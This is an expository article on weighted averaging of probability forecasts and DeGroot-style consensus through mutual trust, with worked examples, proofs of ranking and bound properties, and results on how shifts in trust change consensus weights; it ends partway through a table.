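# Weighted averaging of forecasts and consensus from mutual trust: formal properties and evidence

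## Background: pooling forecasts and reaching consensus through trust

Forecast pooling combines several probability forecasts of the same event into one. It is needed whenever someone has to act on expert opinion and the experts differ. Winkler (1968) described the standard case, in which a decision maker who knows little about an uncertain quantity gets a probability distribution from each of several experts and has to combine them into one. The simplest of the many rules for doing this take a weighted average, which requires deciding how much weight to give each expert.

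One way to choose the weights is to let the experts set them. Each expert states how much it trusts every member of the group, then replaces its own forecast with an average of the group's forecasts, weighted by that trust. The experts repeat the averaging until all their forecasts are the same. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the procedure its general form in 1974. Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to machine-learning models in *Test-time collective prediction*.

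### The linear opinion pool

Suppose that K forecasters give the probabilities p₁, …, p_K for an event. A linear opinion pool is the group forecast

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. The pooled forecast therefore always lies between the lowest and the highest individual forecast, and if everyone gives the same number the pool returns that number.

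The statistician Mervyn Stone described the "opinion pool" in 1961, for a group whose members agree on how much each outcome is worth but disagree on how probable the outcomes are. Stone's rule was to average the members' probability distributions using fixed weights, then choose the decision with the highest expected value under that average. When each of K members has weight 1/K, the pool is a simple average, known as equal weighting. A theorem also supports weighted averages, or linear pools, by singling them out among rules that pool each event separately. Neither Stone's definition nor the theorem determines the weights.

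### One round of averaging

In DeGroot's model, the weights come from a trust matrix, T. The entry T_ij is the share of trust that forecaster i gives to group member j, and T_ii is i's self-trust. Row i contains all of i's shares, which sum to one. The matrix need not be symmetric, since A may trust B more than B trusts A.

Take three forecasters, A, B and C, with these shares and these forecasts for some event:

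| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In one round, every forecaster replaces its forecast by the trust-weighted average of all current forecasts:

- A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69
- B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66
- C: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72

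C began with the lowest forecast and now has the highest, because C places more trust in A than A does. The three forecasts still differ, but by no more than 0.06, down from as much as 0.6.

### Repeated rounds and the consensus weights

Consensus iteration repeats this step with the same trust matrix. The forecasters apply their shares to the new forecasts, then to the ones after that, and so on:

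| Round | A | B | C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.6867 | 0.6864 | 0.6870 | 0.0006 |

The limit is 0.68666…, or about 0.687. The simple average of the original forecasts is 0.6.

If p(0) is the column of original forecasts, the forecasts are Tp(0) after one round and Tᵗp(0) after t rounds, in the notation of *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007). In the example, the rows of T² are (0.49, 0.31, 0.20), (0.48, 0.32, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Each row has non-negative entries that sum to one, so each forecaster's position after two rounds is already a linear opinion pool of the three original forecasts. The weights differ slightly from pool to pool, but further rounds bring the rows closer together until, in the limit,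 they all equal a single row w. The entries of w are the consensus weights, the weights of the original forecasts in the final agreed forecast.

There is no need to run the iteration to find them. Golub and Jackson give a short argument. Suppose the group starts its iteration one round late, from Tp(0) instead of p(0). It passes through the same forecasts as before, minus the first, so it must arrive at the same consensus. Hence w applied to Tp(0) gives the same number as w applied to p(0), whatever the original forecasts were, and this is possible only if

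w = wT.

The vector w is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. It is also the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process that moves from forecaster i to forecaster j with probability T_ij. Each entry of w is the long-run share of time the process spends at the corresponding forecaster.

For the example the equations are easy to solve by hand. Everyone gives C a share of 0.2, so w_C = 0.2 × (w_A + w_B + w_C) = 0.2. The equation for A is w_A = 0.5w_A + 0.4w_B + 0.6w_C. Putting in w_C = 0.2 and w_B = 0.8 − w_A leaves 0.9w_A = 0.44, so w_A = 22/45, w_B = 14/45 and w_C = 9/45. The consensus is

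(22 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3) / 45 = 30.9/45 ≈ 0.687.

A's high forecast carries nearly half of the total weight, so the consensus lies above the simple average. The weights depend only on T. If the same three forecasters, with trust unchanged, forecast 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for another event, the weights are still 22/45, 14/45 and 9/45, and the consensus is about 0.353.

For a single forecaster j, the equation w = wT becomes w_j = w₁T₁j + … + w_KT_Kj. A forecaster's weight is the sum of the trust it receives, with each share multiplied by the weight of the forecaster who gives it. Golub and Jackson, and also Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, point out that Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, has the same structure, with links in place of shares of trust.

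### When the group reaches consensus

The group does not always reach consensus. It does so from every possible set of starting forecasts exactly when some power of T has a strictly positive column. This means that, after some fixed number of rounds, at least one forecaster's original forecast has contributed to everyone's current forecast. DeGroot used this as a sufficient condition, and *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (Agaev and Chebotarev, 2011) lists it alongside other conditions.

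To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that after k rounds every forecaster gives A's original forecast a weight of at least c, where c is above zero. Each current forecast is then c times A's original forecast plus 1 − c times some number within the original range, so the distance between the highest and lowest forecasts is at most 1 − c times what it was. Every further k rounds multiply that distance by at most 1 − c again, so it approaches zero. The condition is also necessary. If the rows of the powers of T all approach the same w, at least one weight in w is above zero because the weights sum to one, and the matching column must eventually be positive in every row.

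Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that every forecaster gives every other some trust, however little, which makes all columns positive from the start. Consensus can be reached with much less. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give an example with three agents. Agent 1 splits its trust evenly among all three, agent 2 splits its trust evenly between itself and agent 1, and agent 3 gives a quarter to agent 2 and keeps the rest. Agent 3 places no direct trust in agent 1, but all three give some trust to agent 2, so the condition holds. From starting opinions of 1, 0 and 0, the group converges to 3/11, which is also agent 1's consensus weight because the other two started at 0.

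The slides note two separate facts about this outcome: the opinions stopped moving, and they stopped at the same place. Either can fail.

Two groups that ignore each other settle on separate forecasts. Suppose A and B split their trust evenly between themselves, C and D do the same, and the four forecasts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. After one round A and B are at 0.8 and C and D are at 0.2, and these forecasts no longer change. No power of T has a positive column, because neither pair gives any weight to the other. Agaev and Chebotarev give a larger case with seven members. Members 1 to 3 listen only to one another, and so do members 4 and 5, while members 6 and 7 listen to each other and to both closed groups. The closed groups reach separate agreements. Member 6's final forecast puts about 73 per cent of its weight on the agreement among members 1 to 3 and 27 per cent on the agreement between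 members 4 and 5. For member 7, the weights are about 36 and 64 per cent. The original forecasts of members 6 and 7 have no influence on anyone's final position, including their own. Similarly, in groups that do reach consensus, a forecaster whom the closed group at the centre never consults has a consensus weight of zero.

Two forecasters who each trust only the other do not settle. If A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.3, A moves to 0.3 and B to 0.9, and they swap back in the next round. The powers of T alternate between two matrices, each with a zero in every column. Golub and Jackson show that in a group where trust leads, directly or through others, from every member to every other, the forecasts converge exactly when the lengths of all loops of trust have no common divisor greater than one. A loop is a chain of trust that returns to the forecaster where it began, and its length is the number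 of steps in the chain. Self-trust is a loop of length one, so a single member with some self-trust is enough for such a group to converge. A group can also converge without any self-trust, as in one of their examples, which has loops of two and three steps and converges with weights 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

These results concern agreement from any starting point. A group that fails the condition can still agree if its initial forecasts happen to allow it. An example in Păun (2025), *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus*, can be restated in probabilities. Suppose A and B split their trust evenly between themselves, C trusts only C, and their forecasts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. After one round all three forecasts are 0.3, even though C and the other two place no trust in each other. Păun also recounts that R. L. Berger found an incorrect statement on this point in DeGroot's 1974 paper.

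### How fast the forecasts converge

The second-largest eigenvalue of T, in absolute value, determines how quickly the forecasts converge. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to the consensus. The others determine how the disagreement shrinks, and the largest of these in absolute value eventually dominates, so after many rounds each further round multiplies the remaining disagreement by roughly that number. The running example has eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0, so the gap in the table falls by a factor of ten every round. In the MIT example the second eigenvalue is 1/2, so the gap roughly halves each round.

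Convergence can be much slower. Suppose that one of the two forecasters who trust only each other takes on a self-trust of 0.1. The second eigenvalue is then −0.9. The minus sign means that the forecaster with the higher forecast switches each round. The gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. The two kinds of failure are limiting cases in which the disagreement does not fade. The eigenvalue 1 occurs twice when two groups ignore each other, and the second eigenvalue is −1 when two forecasters swap forecasts each round.

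The speed of convergence matters for a committee that can meet only three times, but Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a large society agrees is unrelated to whether it converges to the truth. Anyone who knows the trust matrix T can also find the consensus weights w without holding any rounds, by solving w = wT.

### From a description of influence to a norm

The model began in social psychology. In 1956 John R. P. French proposed a theory of how people with power over one another change their opinions. Each person who influences you pulls your opinion towards theirs, with a force that grows with their power over you and with the distance between the two opinions. Your attachment to your present view pulls you back towards it. French assumed that you move to the point where the forces cancel. If the forces are proportional to distance, that point is an average of the opinions, weighted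 by the strength of each pull per unit of distance. The later model uses the same averaging step.

The mathematician Frank Harary extended the theory in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (1959), which Cartwright edited. Harary studied the case in which all existing influences are equally strong, so that each member moves to the plain mean of its own opinion and those of the people who influence it. The chapter connects the model to Markov chains and defines a member's "relative influence", which is the same as the consensus weight. In one three-member group, the relative influences are about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, even though every member averages with equal weights, because the members have different positions in the network. Members in this version always count their own opinion, so they cannot swap opinions forever, and Harary proved that opinions always settle. Harary also proved that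 the group ends in agreement if and only if all its closed groups reach the same final opinion. This criterion covers cases such as Păun's, where they do so by coincidence, and it came fifteen years before DeGroot's error.

DeGroot (1974) allowed any trust matrix and presented the procedure as a way for a group to reach a consensus, but the paper was mainly mathematical. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner supplied the philosophical argument in 1981. Martini and Sprenger (2015) trace this history and set out the argument in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*. If you respect the other members' judgement to some degree, refusing to average with them contradicts that respect, because it gives them a weight of zero. After one round you still disagree and still respect them, so the same reasoning applies again each round until no disagreement remains. On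 this view, a group whose members honestly report how much they trust each other ought to adopt the consensus.

Martini and Sprenger report the objections that it is unclear why respect should lead to a linear average rather than, say, a geometric one, and that trust may reflect reputation, age or gender more than competence. The most prominent objection is to the repeated averaging. Lehrer and Wagner's second defence of it was that later rounds bring in higher orders of expertise. The first order is skill at judging the question, the second is skill at judging who has that skill, and so on. Martini and Sprenger find it absurd that a fifth or sixth order should matter as much as the first. They also object that the defence from continuing disagreement leaves out members who know little about the question but are good at spotting who knows more.

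Golub and Jackson raise a related difficulty using probability theory. Suppose that each forecast is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, and that each forecaster weights the others by how precise it believes them to be. Then the first round follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. Later rounds do not if the forecasters keep the same weights, because everyone's forecast already contains parts of everyone else's and the forecasters count the same information several times. However, Martini and Sprenger cite work that represents the repeated revisions as a form of Bayesian updating, so the procedure can at least be interpreted as rational. This claim is more modest than Lehrer and Wagner's, and the argument that reason requires repetition seems weak where the question has a factual answer. The mathematics of w holds equally if T describes how people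 in fact influence one another, which is how Martini and Sprenger, in earlier work with Mark Colyvan, preferred to read the model.

### Where the weights can come from

Mutual trust is one possible source of weights for a linear opinion pool. It requires nothing from outside the group, such as questions with known answers, so a group can use it for a one-off event. But it requires many judgements about people. Each forecaster has to assign a share of trust to every member of the group, including themselves, so twenty forecasters have to state four hundred shares.

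An organiser can replace these judgements with measurements by using the forecasters' track records. A common method in risk analysis, dating back to Roger Cooke's work of 1991, is to ask the experts a set of agreed "seed" questions and weight each expert by how well they answer. The organiser can also update the weights as more forecasts come due. In the running example, if C had the best record and the organiser gave A, B and C weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the pool would be 0.51, well below the 0.687 that results from their trust in A. Trust and track records overlap as sources of weights when forecasters compute their trust from one another's past errors, as in the scheme of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

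Equal weighting uses no information about the forecasters. Martini and Sprenger say it suits situations where expertise is hard to identify or where the procedure must treat members anonymously, as an election does. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add, on statistical grounds, that the simple average is the best choice when the forecasters are alike in quality and have learned from independent data of the same kind. Equal weighting ignores differences in skill but also avoids errors in estimating them, so it is the usual benchmark for schemes with unequal weights.

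## Proofs about ranking and bounds: how final weights follow from trust

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove three properties of consensus iteration as part of what they call a "basic sanity check" on their method. Unanimity means that if all forecasters already agree, they keep their forecast. Ranking preservation means that if every forecaster trusts A at least as much as B, then A's consensus weight is at least B's. The trust bounds mean that each forecaster's weight lies between the smallest and largest shares of trust that any forecaster, including itself, gives it.

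Ranking preservation and the trust bounds both follow from w = wT, written out for a single forecaster j:

w_j = w₁T₁j + w₂T₂j + … + w_KT_Kj.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so w_j is a weighted average of the entries in column j of the trust matrix, which are the shares of trust that j receives.

### The three proofs

The unanimity property requires only that each row of the trust matrix sum to one. If every current forecast is 0.7, any weighted average of them is also 0.7, so no round of averaging changes the forecasts. This is true even in a group that would never agree from other starting points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues take the property from Lehrer and Wagner, who require it of any rule for combining opinions. Every linear opinion pool has it, so it is no reason to prefer trust weights to other weights.

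For ranking preservation, take the equation for A and subtract the equation for B:

w_A − w_B = w₁(T₁A − T₁B) + … + w_K(T_KA − T_KB).

If every forecaster trusts A at least as much as B, no bracket or weight in the sum is negative, so w_A is at least w_B. If every forecaster trusts A strictly more, w_A is strictly larger, because at least one weight in the sum is positive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the same argument in terms of the Markov chain. If the random process starts at a forecaster drawn with probabilities w, its position after one step still has probabilities w. From every starting point, it is at least as likely to step to A as to B, so w_A is at least w_B.

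The trust bounds hold because w_j is a weighted average of the entries of column j, and so lies between the smallest and largest of them.

In the running example, everyone trusts A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. The weights follow that order and respect the bounds:

| | Least trust received | Consensus weight | Most trust received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.489 | 0.6 |
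| B | 0.2 | 0.311 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

C's weight needs no calculation. When everyone gives a forecaster the same share, the two bounds meet and the weight equals that share.

The example also shows that the ranking proposition holds more widely than its wording suggests. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require that if one forecaster trusts A at least as much as B, then all must. Read literally, this excludes the group, because the condition fails when A and B are swapped. B gives A and B equal shares, and so trusts B at least as much as A, but A and C trust B less than A. The proof still covers the group because it uses only the fact that every forecaster trusts A at least as much as B.

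The preprint's appendix contains two slips. The proof of the bounds has "max" on both sides, but the lower bound needs "min". The appendix also has w = Tw instead of w = wT. Since every row of T sums to one, equal weights always solve w = Tw, so a program that solved this equation would return the simple average however the trust was distributed.

### Tighter bounds from more rounds

If w = wT, then wT² = (wT)T = wT = w, and likewise for every higher power. The weight w_j therefore also lies between the smallest and largest entries of column j in T², T³ and so on. For A in the running example:

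| Matrix | Smallest entry in A's column | Largest entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| T² | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| T³ | 0.488 | 0.490 | 0.002 |

The bounds cannot widen from one power of T to the next. Each entry in a column of Tᵗ⁺¹ is a weighted average of the entries in the same column of Tᵗ, so it cannot fall outside their range. The gap between the bounds shrinks to zero for every forecaster if and only if the group reaches consensus from every starting point.

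The bounds on a forecaster's final weight do not always meet. If two forecasters trust only each other, every column of every power of the trust matrix contains a 0 and a 1, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1. *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees* (Martini, 2011) gives an example with four members in two pairs, with no trust between the pairs. In one pair, A gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to B, and B gives 0.2 to A and 0.8 to itself. After many rounds, A's original opinion has a weight of 0.4 in the opinions of A and B and 0 in those of the other pair, so the bounds for A settle at 0 and 0.4.

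When the gaps do close, they can be used to decide when to stop computing. *Trust-based Multiagent Consensus For Weightings Aggregation* (Yun and Croitoru, 2020) applies DeGroot's model to agents, such as traffic drones, that must agree on how to weigh conflicting arguments about what they observe. The program raises the trust matrix T to higher powers until no two rows differ by more than a chosen amount in any entry, then takes the first row as the consensus weights. The bounds guarantee that each weight is then within that amount of its true value. In tests on random matrices for 50 to 2,000 agents, larger groups needed fewer rounds. Random trust shares speed up convergence because each entry of T² averages over many unrelated entries of T. Real groups with cliques would converge more slowly.

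Mendler-Dünner and colleagues run about 30 rounds, which they find is usually more than enough. Their program then returns the simple average of the forecasters' positions, in case some disagreement remains. The weights in that average are the column means of Tᵗ, so they too lie within the bounds.

### When forecasters rank one another differently

Ranking preservation applies to A and B only if B trusts A at least as much as it trusts itself. If every forecaster ranks itself first, this condition fails for every pair.

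Such self-confidence is common in practice. In the scheme of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, each model's owner sets the shares of trust by testing all the models, its own included, on its own training data. A model tends to look good on the data that shaped it. Martini has an example with three weather forecasters who estimate the chance of rain, and each of them also gives itself the largest share:

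| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The consensus weights are about 0.35, 0.17 and 0.48, and the group agrees on 0.58, compared with a simple average of 0.65. The weights fall in the same order as average trust, but the ranking proposition does not imply this order here, because no pair meets its condition.

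In some schemes, members give themselves the largest share by design. Martini describes one that Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls developed in 2006 for a Californian conservation project, where a committee had to weigh criteria for choosing urban open spaces. The scheme bases trust on similarity of opinion. The share i gives to k is proportional to 1 − |p_i − p_k|, so members give themselves the most and like-minded members nearly as much. With forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and shares computed once at the start, the consensus weights are about 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. The middle forecaster gets slightly more weight for being close to both others. Ranking preservation does not apply to any two members who disagree, but the trust bounds still do.

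Without the condition, the consensus can overrule a majority:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Everyone gives A 0.6, so w_A = 0.6 and B and C share the remaining 0.4. A gives B 0.1 and C 0.3, while B and C each give B 0.3 and C 0.1. Then w_B = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18 and w_C = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. C gets more weight than B, although two of the three forecasters, B and C themselves, trust B more. B also has higher average trust, 0.233 compared with 0.167 for C. If A forecasts 0.5, B 0.9 and C 0.1, the consensus is 0.484, whereas weights equal to average trust would give 0.527.

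The subtraction in the ranking proof explains the result. Each forecaster's contribution to the comparison between B and C is its consensus weight times the difference between the shares it gives them. All three differences are 0.2 in size, so A's contribution, with a weight of 0.6, is larger than those of B and C together, whose weights total 0.4.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the shares mean. B and C each give A more than half of their trust. If they trust A's judgement in general, they have reason to accept A's opinion of B and C as well, but not if they trust only A's forecasts, because a good forecaster may be a poor judge of other forecasters. Lehrer and Wagner's extended model uses higher orders of expertise to separate these two kinds of trust. Members state new shares for the second round, based on how well they think each member judges the others. If A, B and C consider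 one another equally good judges of forecasters, each second-round share is one third, the final weights equal average trust, and B finishes above C. But Martini notes that the extended model needs stronger conditions to converge.

A forecaster in A's position also has power over the group's choices. Yun and Croitoru let each agent divide a score of one among several options, and the group picks the option with the highest consensus score. An agent with more than half of the total weight can always decide the winner by putting its entire score on one option, which then receives more than half of the total. Similarly, when the group averages probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such a forecaster can decide which outcome the group considers most likely. An organiser can rule this out in advance with the upper trust bound. If no member places more than half of their trust in any one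 member, including themselves, then no member's weight exceeds one half.

### Self-trust and the bounds

The bounds must include the trust a forecaster places in itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the correct formula, which takes the minimum and maximum over the whole column, including self-trust. But their prose wrongly describes the bounds as the least and most trust a forecaster receives "from any of the other agents".

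A member's final weight can be higher than the trust any other member gives them. In the running example, B receives 0.3 from A and 0.2 from C but has a weight of 0.311, because B's self-trust is 0.4. Among Martini's weather forecasters, C receives 0.42 from A and 0.38 from B but has a weight of 0.48.

The excess can be much larger:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
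| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Here w_C = 0.4(1 − w_C) + 0.8w_C, which gives w_C = 2/3. A and B have 1/6 each. Neither A nor B wanted C to have more than 0.4, but their own positions drift towards C as the rounds continue:

| Rounds | Weight of C's original forecast in A's and B's positions | Its weight in C's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.688 |
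| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the second round, A gives a weight of 0.4 to C's current position, which still consists mostly of C's original forecast. A also averages in B's position and its own, both of which already contain some of C's forecast. C changes its position only a little in each round. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, raise this as an objection to repeated averaging, because once a few rounds have spread the relevant information, further rounds may only add bias and reward stubbornness.

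Low self-trust has the opposite effect. Suppose A and B keep their shares, but C gives itself only 0.1 and splits the rest evenly between them. C's weight is then 4/13, or about 0.31, below the 0.4 that A and B each give it. A forecaster's final weight is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest trust it receives from others only if its self-trust is also in that range, because including self-trust then leaves the minimum and maximum unchanged.

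High self-trust may be justified, because forecasters often know better than others how carefully they worked. It may also reflect vanity or an attempt to steer the result. Lehrer and Wagner assume there is no such steering, since their argument for adopting the consensus applies only if the shares are honest and disinterested. The averaging does not enforce this, so the organiser of a real group has to check self-trust separately.

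### What zero trust does

A single zero in a forecaster's column of T reduces the lower bound on its weight to zero, which is uninformative because no weight can be negative. Higher powers of T can give a positive lower bound. In the three-agent example from the MIT slides, agent 3 gives agent 1 no trust, so the bounds from T on agent 1's weight are 0 and 0.5. But agent 3 trusts agent 2, who trusts agent 1, and the bounds from T² are 0.125 and 0.417. The actual weight is 3/11, or about 0.273.

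Lehrer and Wagner's condition for everyone to end with a positive weight, as Martini reports it, is that a chain of positive respect runs from each member to every other and at least one member gives itself some weight. If a group reaches consensus without all of those chains, only the closed group at its centre has any weight, and Yun and Croitoru add that every member of that closed group has a positive weight.

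The fourth of the four drones has an obstructed view. It gives itself a trust weight of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3, while the others give it 0. The consensus weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The fourth drone put 0.7 of its score on one option, but the group's final score for that option is 0.05, all of it from the third drone. The fourth drone's trust in itself doesn't give its initial view any final weight, because in each round it replaces nine tenths of its position with the others' views, and the others give its view no weight.

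A very small share of trust is formally different from zero, but its effect can be nearly the same. If each of the other drones gave the fourth 0.01, its weight would be about 0.011. In a divided group, however, tiny shares can determine the final weights. If A and B in Martini's two pairs each move 0.001 of their trust to the other pair, while C and D each move 0.003, the four now reach a consensus in which A and B together hold three quarters of the weight. If the two numbers are swapped, A and B hold one quarter. The weights depend only on the ratio of these shares, and nobody can estimate trust to the third decimal place. Agreement would also be very slow, taking about 575 rounds to reduce the gap between the pairs to a tenth of its original size.

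This makes it important to know whether forecasters may give one another zero trust. In 1985 the philosopher Peter Forrest devoted an article to Lehrer and Wagner's theory and "the zero weight problem". Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid zeros by setting trust in proportion to one divided by a model's mean squared error, a value that is positive however bad the model is. People who state their own shares have no such formula, and Lehrer considers it dogmatism for them to give everyone else zero.

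Martini and colleagues find this answer incomplete because it binds only those who already accept the model. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, for instance, has defended "epistemic egoism without apology", the view that you need not change your mind when an equally competent person disagrees with you, unless you have separate evidence that you are wrong. Martini and colleagues argue that Lehrer's objection to dogmatism is moral, and that a moral objection does not make a particular way of averaging rational.

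They then offer a better defence. It is odd to hold that the probability is 0.9 while admitting that someone you trust on such questions puts it at 0.3. You can remove the tension by revising either your forecast or your trust. Cutting your trust to zero may be defensible for one person, but if everyone does it the group never reaches a decision. A group that must act therefore has a good reason to avoid having everyone assign zeros. The reason is weaker for giving any particular member a positive share, since some people are guessing, and consensus requires only that some member's forecast eventually reach everyone. The argument also doesn't establish how large a share should be, which was the deciding question for the two pairs.

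Zeros can also come from a rule rather than a judgement about competence. In the "bounded confidence" model of Hegselmann and Krause, which Martini discusses, people average only with those whose opinions are close to their own. A delegate who proposes cutting emissions by 10 per cent might listen to someone who proposes 8.5 per cent and ignore someone who proposes 5. The shares change as opinions move, so the fixed weights w no longer describe the result. Opinions always settle, but the group may agree, split into two camps or break into many, depending on how large a difference people tolerate.

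### Merging two groups

Nurmi (1985), in *Some properties of the Lehrer-Wagner method for reaching rational consensus*, examined the method as a rule for group choice, taking up some questions that Wagner had suggested. According to Martini, Nurmi argued that the method is not consistent in the sense used in social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. A rule is consistent in this sense if two groups that choose the same option separately also choose it when merged.

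It is easy to construct a failure. Suppose A and B form one group and C and D another. A and C forecast 0.9, and B and D forecast 0.1. Within each group both members give 0.7 to the optimist and 0.3 to the sceptic, so each group's consensus is 0.66 and both consider the event more likely than not. When the groups merge, everyone keeps half of their trust for their old group, in the same proportions, and gives the other half to the sceptic in the new one:

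| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Trust in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The optimists now have weights of 0.175 each and the sceptics 0.325 each. The consensus falls to 0.38, so the merged group considers the event less likely than not.

Equal weighting cannot produce this reversal, because the average of a merged group lies between the averages of its parts. The same is true of any pool that weights each forecaster in proportion to a fixed score, such as a track record. Inconsistency is a serious defect in an election, where voters could gain by splitting or combining districts. It is less troubling for forecasts, because merged forecasters have to state how much they trust people they had not previously assessed, whereas merging districts leaves the ballots unchanged. In this case, all four forecasters chose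 to rely on a sceptic.

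## Proofs about changes in trust: who gains weight when trust shifts

"More trust means more weight" can be a claim about two forecasters in the same group, as in ranking preservation, or about one forecaster before and after somebody's trust changes. The second claim is harder to prove.

In the running example, suppose B moves 0.2 of its trust from itself to C. Its row changes from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the other rows stay the same.

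| | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.311 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.250 |

C gains weight, as expected. A gains too, although nobody trusts A more than before. The equation w = wT doesn't directly show that C had to gain, because the weights of those who trust C also changed. B now trusts C twice as much but has less weight.

### Two theorems from web search

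Chien, Dwork and colleagues (2004), in *Link Evolution*, proved that the forecaster who receives the shifted trust always gains weight. They were studying PageRank, and the computer scientist Moni Naor had asked whether a new link to a page could lower that page's score. Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic, made them suspect that even the seemingly obvious answer needed a proof.

Their theorems hold for any regular trust matrix, meaning one with some power whose entries are all positive. In such a group every member's original forecast eventually reaches everyone. Suppose that one member, i, raises its share for j and raises no other share, and that the matrix is regular before and after. Then:

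- j's consensus weight strictly rises (Theorem 2.6).
- j stays ahead of everyone it was ahead of, and does not fall behind anyone it was level with (Theorem 2.9).

The members i and j may be the same, so a forecaster who raises its self-trust also raises its own weight.

### Why the weight must rise

Let E be the change in the trust matrix, so that the new matrix is T + E, and let w̃ be the new weights. Only row i of E is non-zero. Its entries sum to zero, and only the entry for j is positive. In the example, B's row of E is (0, −0.2, 0.2).

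The proof uses the fundamental matrix of the Markov chain,

Z = (I − T + W)⁻¹ = I + (T − W) + (T² − W) + …,

where I is the identity matrix and every row of W is w. Its entries compare starting points. If the random process starts at C instead of B, the number of extra visits it can expect to make to A, over the whole future, is Z_CA − Z_BA. In the running example, Z is:

| Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
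| A | 1.012 | −0.012 | 0 |
| B | −0.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| C | 0.123 | −0.123 | 1 |

A formula that P. J. Schweitzer published in 1968 connects Z to the change in the weights:

w̃ − w = w̃EZ.

The new weights satisfy w̃ = w̃(T + E), so w̃(I − T) = w̃E. They also sum to one, so w̃W = w. Adding the two equations gives w̃(I − T + W) = w̃E + w. Multiplying on the right by Z, and using wZ = w, gives the formula.

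Because E has only one non-zero row, the formula is simple to apply. When i moves an amount δ from m to j, member k's weight changes by

w̃_i × δ × (Z_jk − Z_mk).

In the example, w̃_B × δ = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The weights change by 0.05 × (0.123 + 0.099) ≈ 0.011 for A, 0.05 × (−0.123 − 1.099) ≈ −0.061 for B and 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05 for C. These changes match the table of weights.

It remains to show that Z_jj is the largest entry in column j. A process that starts at another member m takes M_mj steps on average to first reach j. It makes no visits to j during those steps, whereas at its long-run rate it would have made w_jM_mj visits. From then on it behaves like a process that started at j. Hence Z_jj − Z_mj = w_jM_mj, which is positive. Any trust that i moves to j comes from members with a smaller entry in that column, so j gains. The gain is strict because i has positive weight, as every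 member of a regular group does. The shift would not change anyone's weight if i had none.

Chien and colleagues also print a proof by Tim Roughgarden that avoids matrices. The weight w_j is one divided by the average time the process takes to return to j. That average depends on the paths that leave j and have not yet returned. None of these paths includes a step from i to j, because that step would end at j, so the extra trust from i to j makes none of them more likely. Some become less likely because i now gives less trust to others. The average return time therefore falls and w_j rises.

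### Who else gains

For a member k other than j and m, the change in weight equals w̃_i × δ × w_k × (M_mk − M_jk). So k gains weight if following trust from j reaches k in fewer steps, on average, than following it from m. In the example, reaching A takes an average of 1.82 steps from C and 2.27 from B. A gains weight because C relies on A more than B does. Member m always loses weight if i takes the trust from m alone.

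A third party can gain more than the forecaster who receives the trust:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B before | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B after | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
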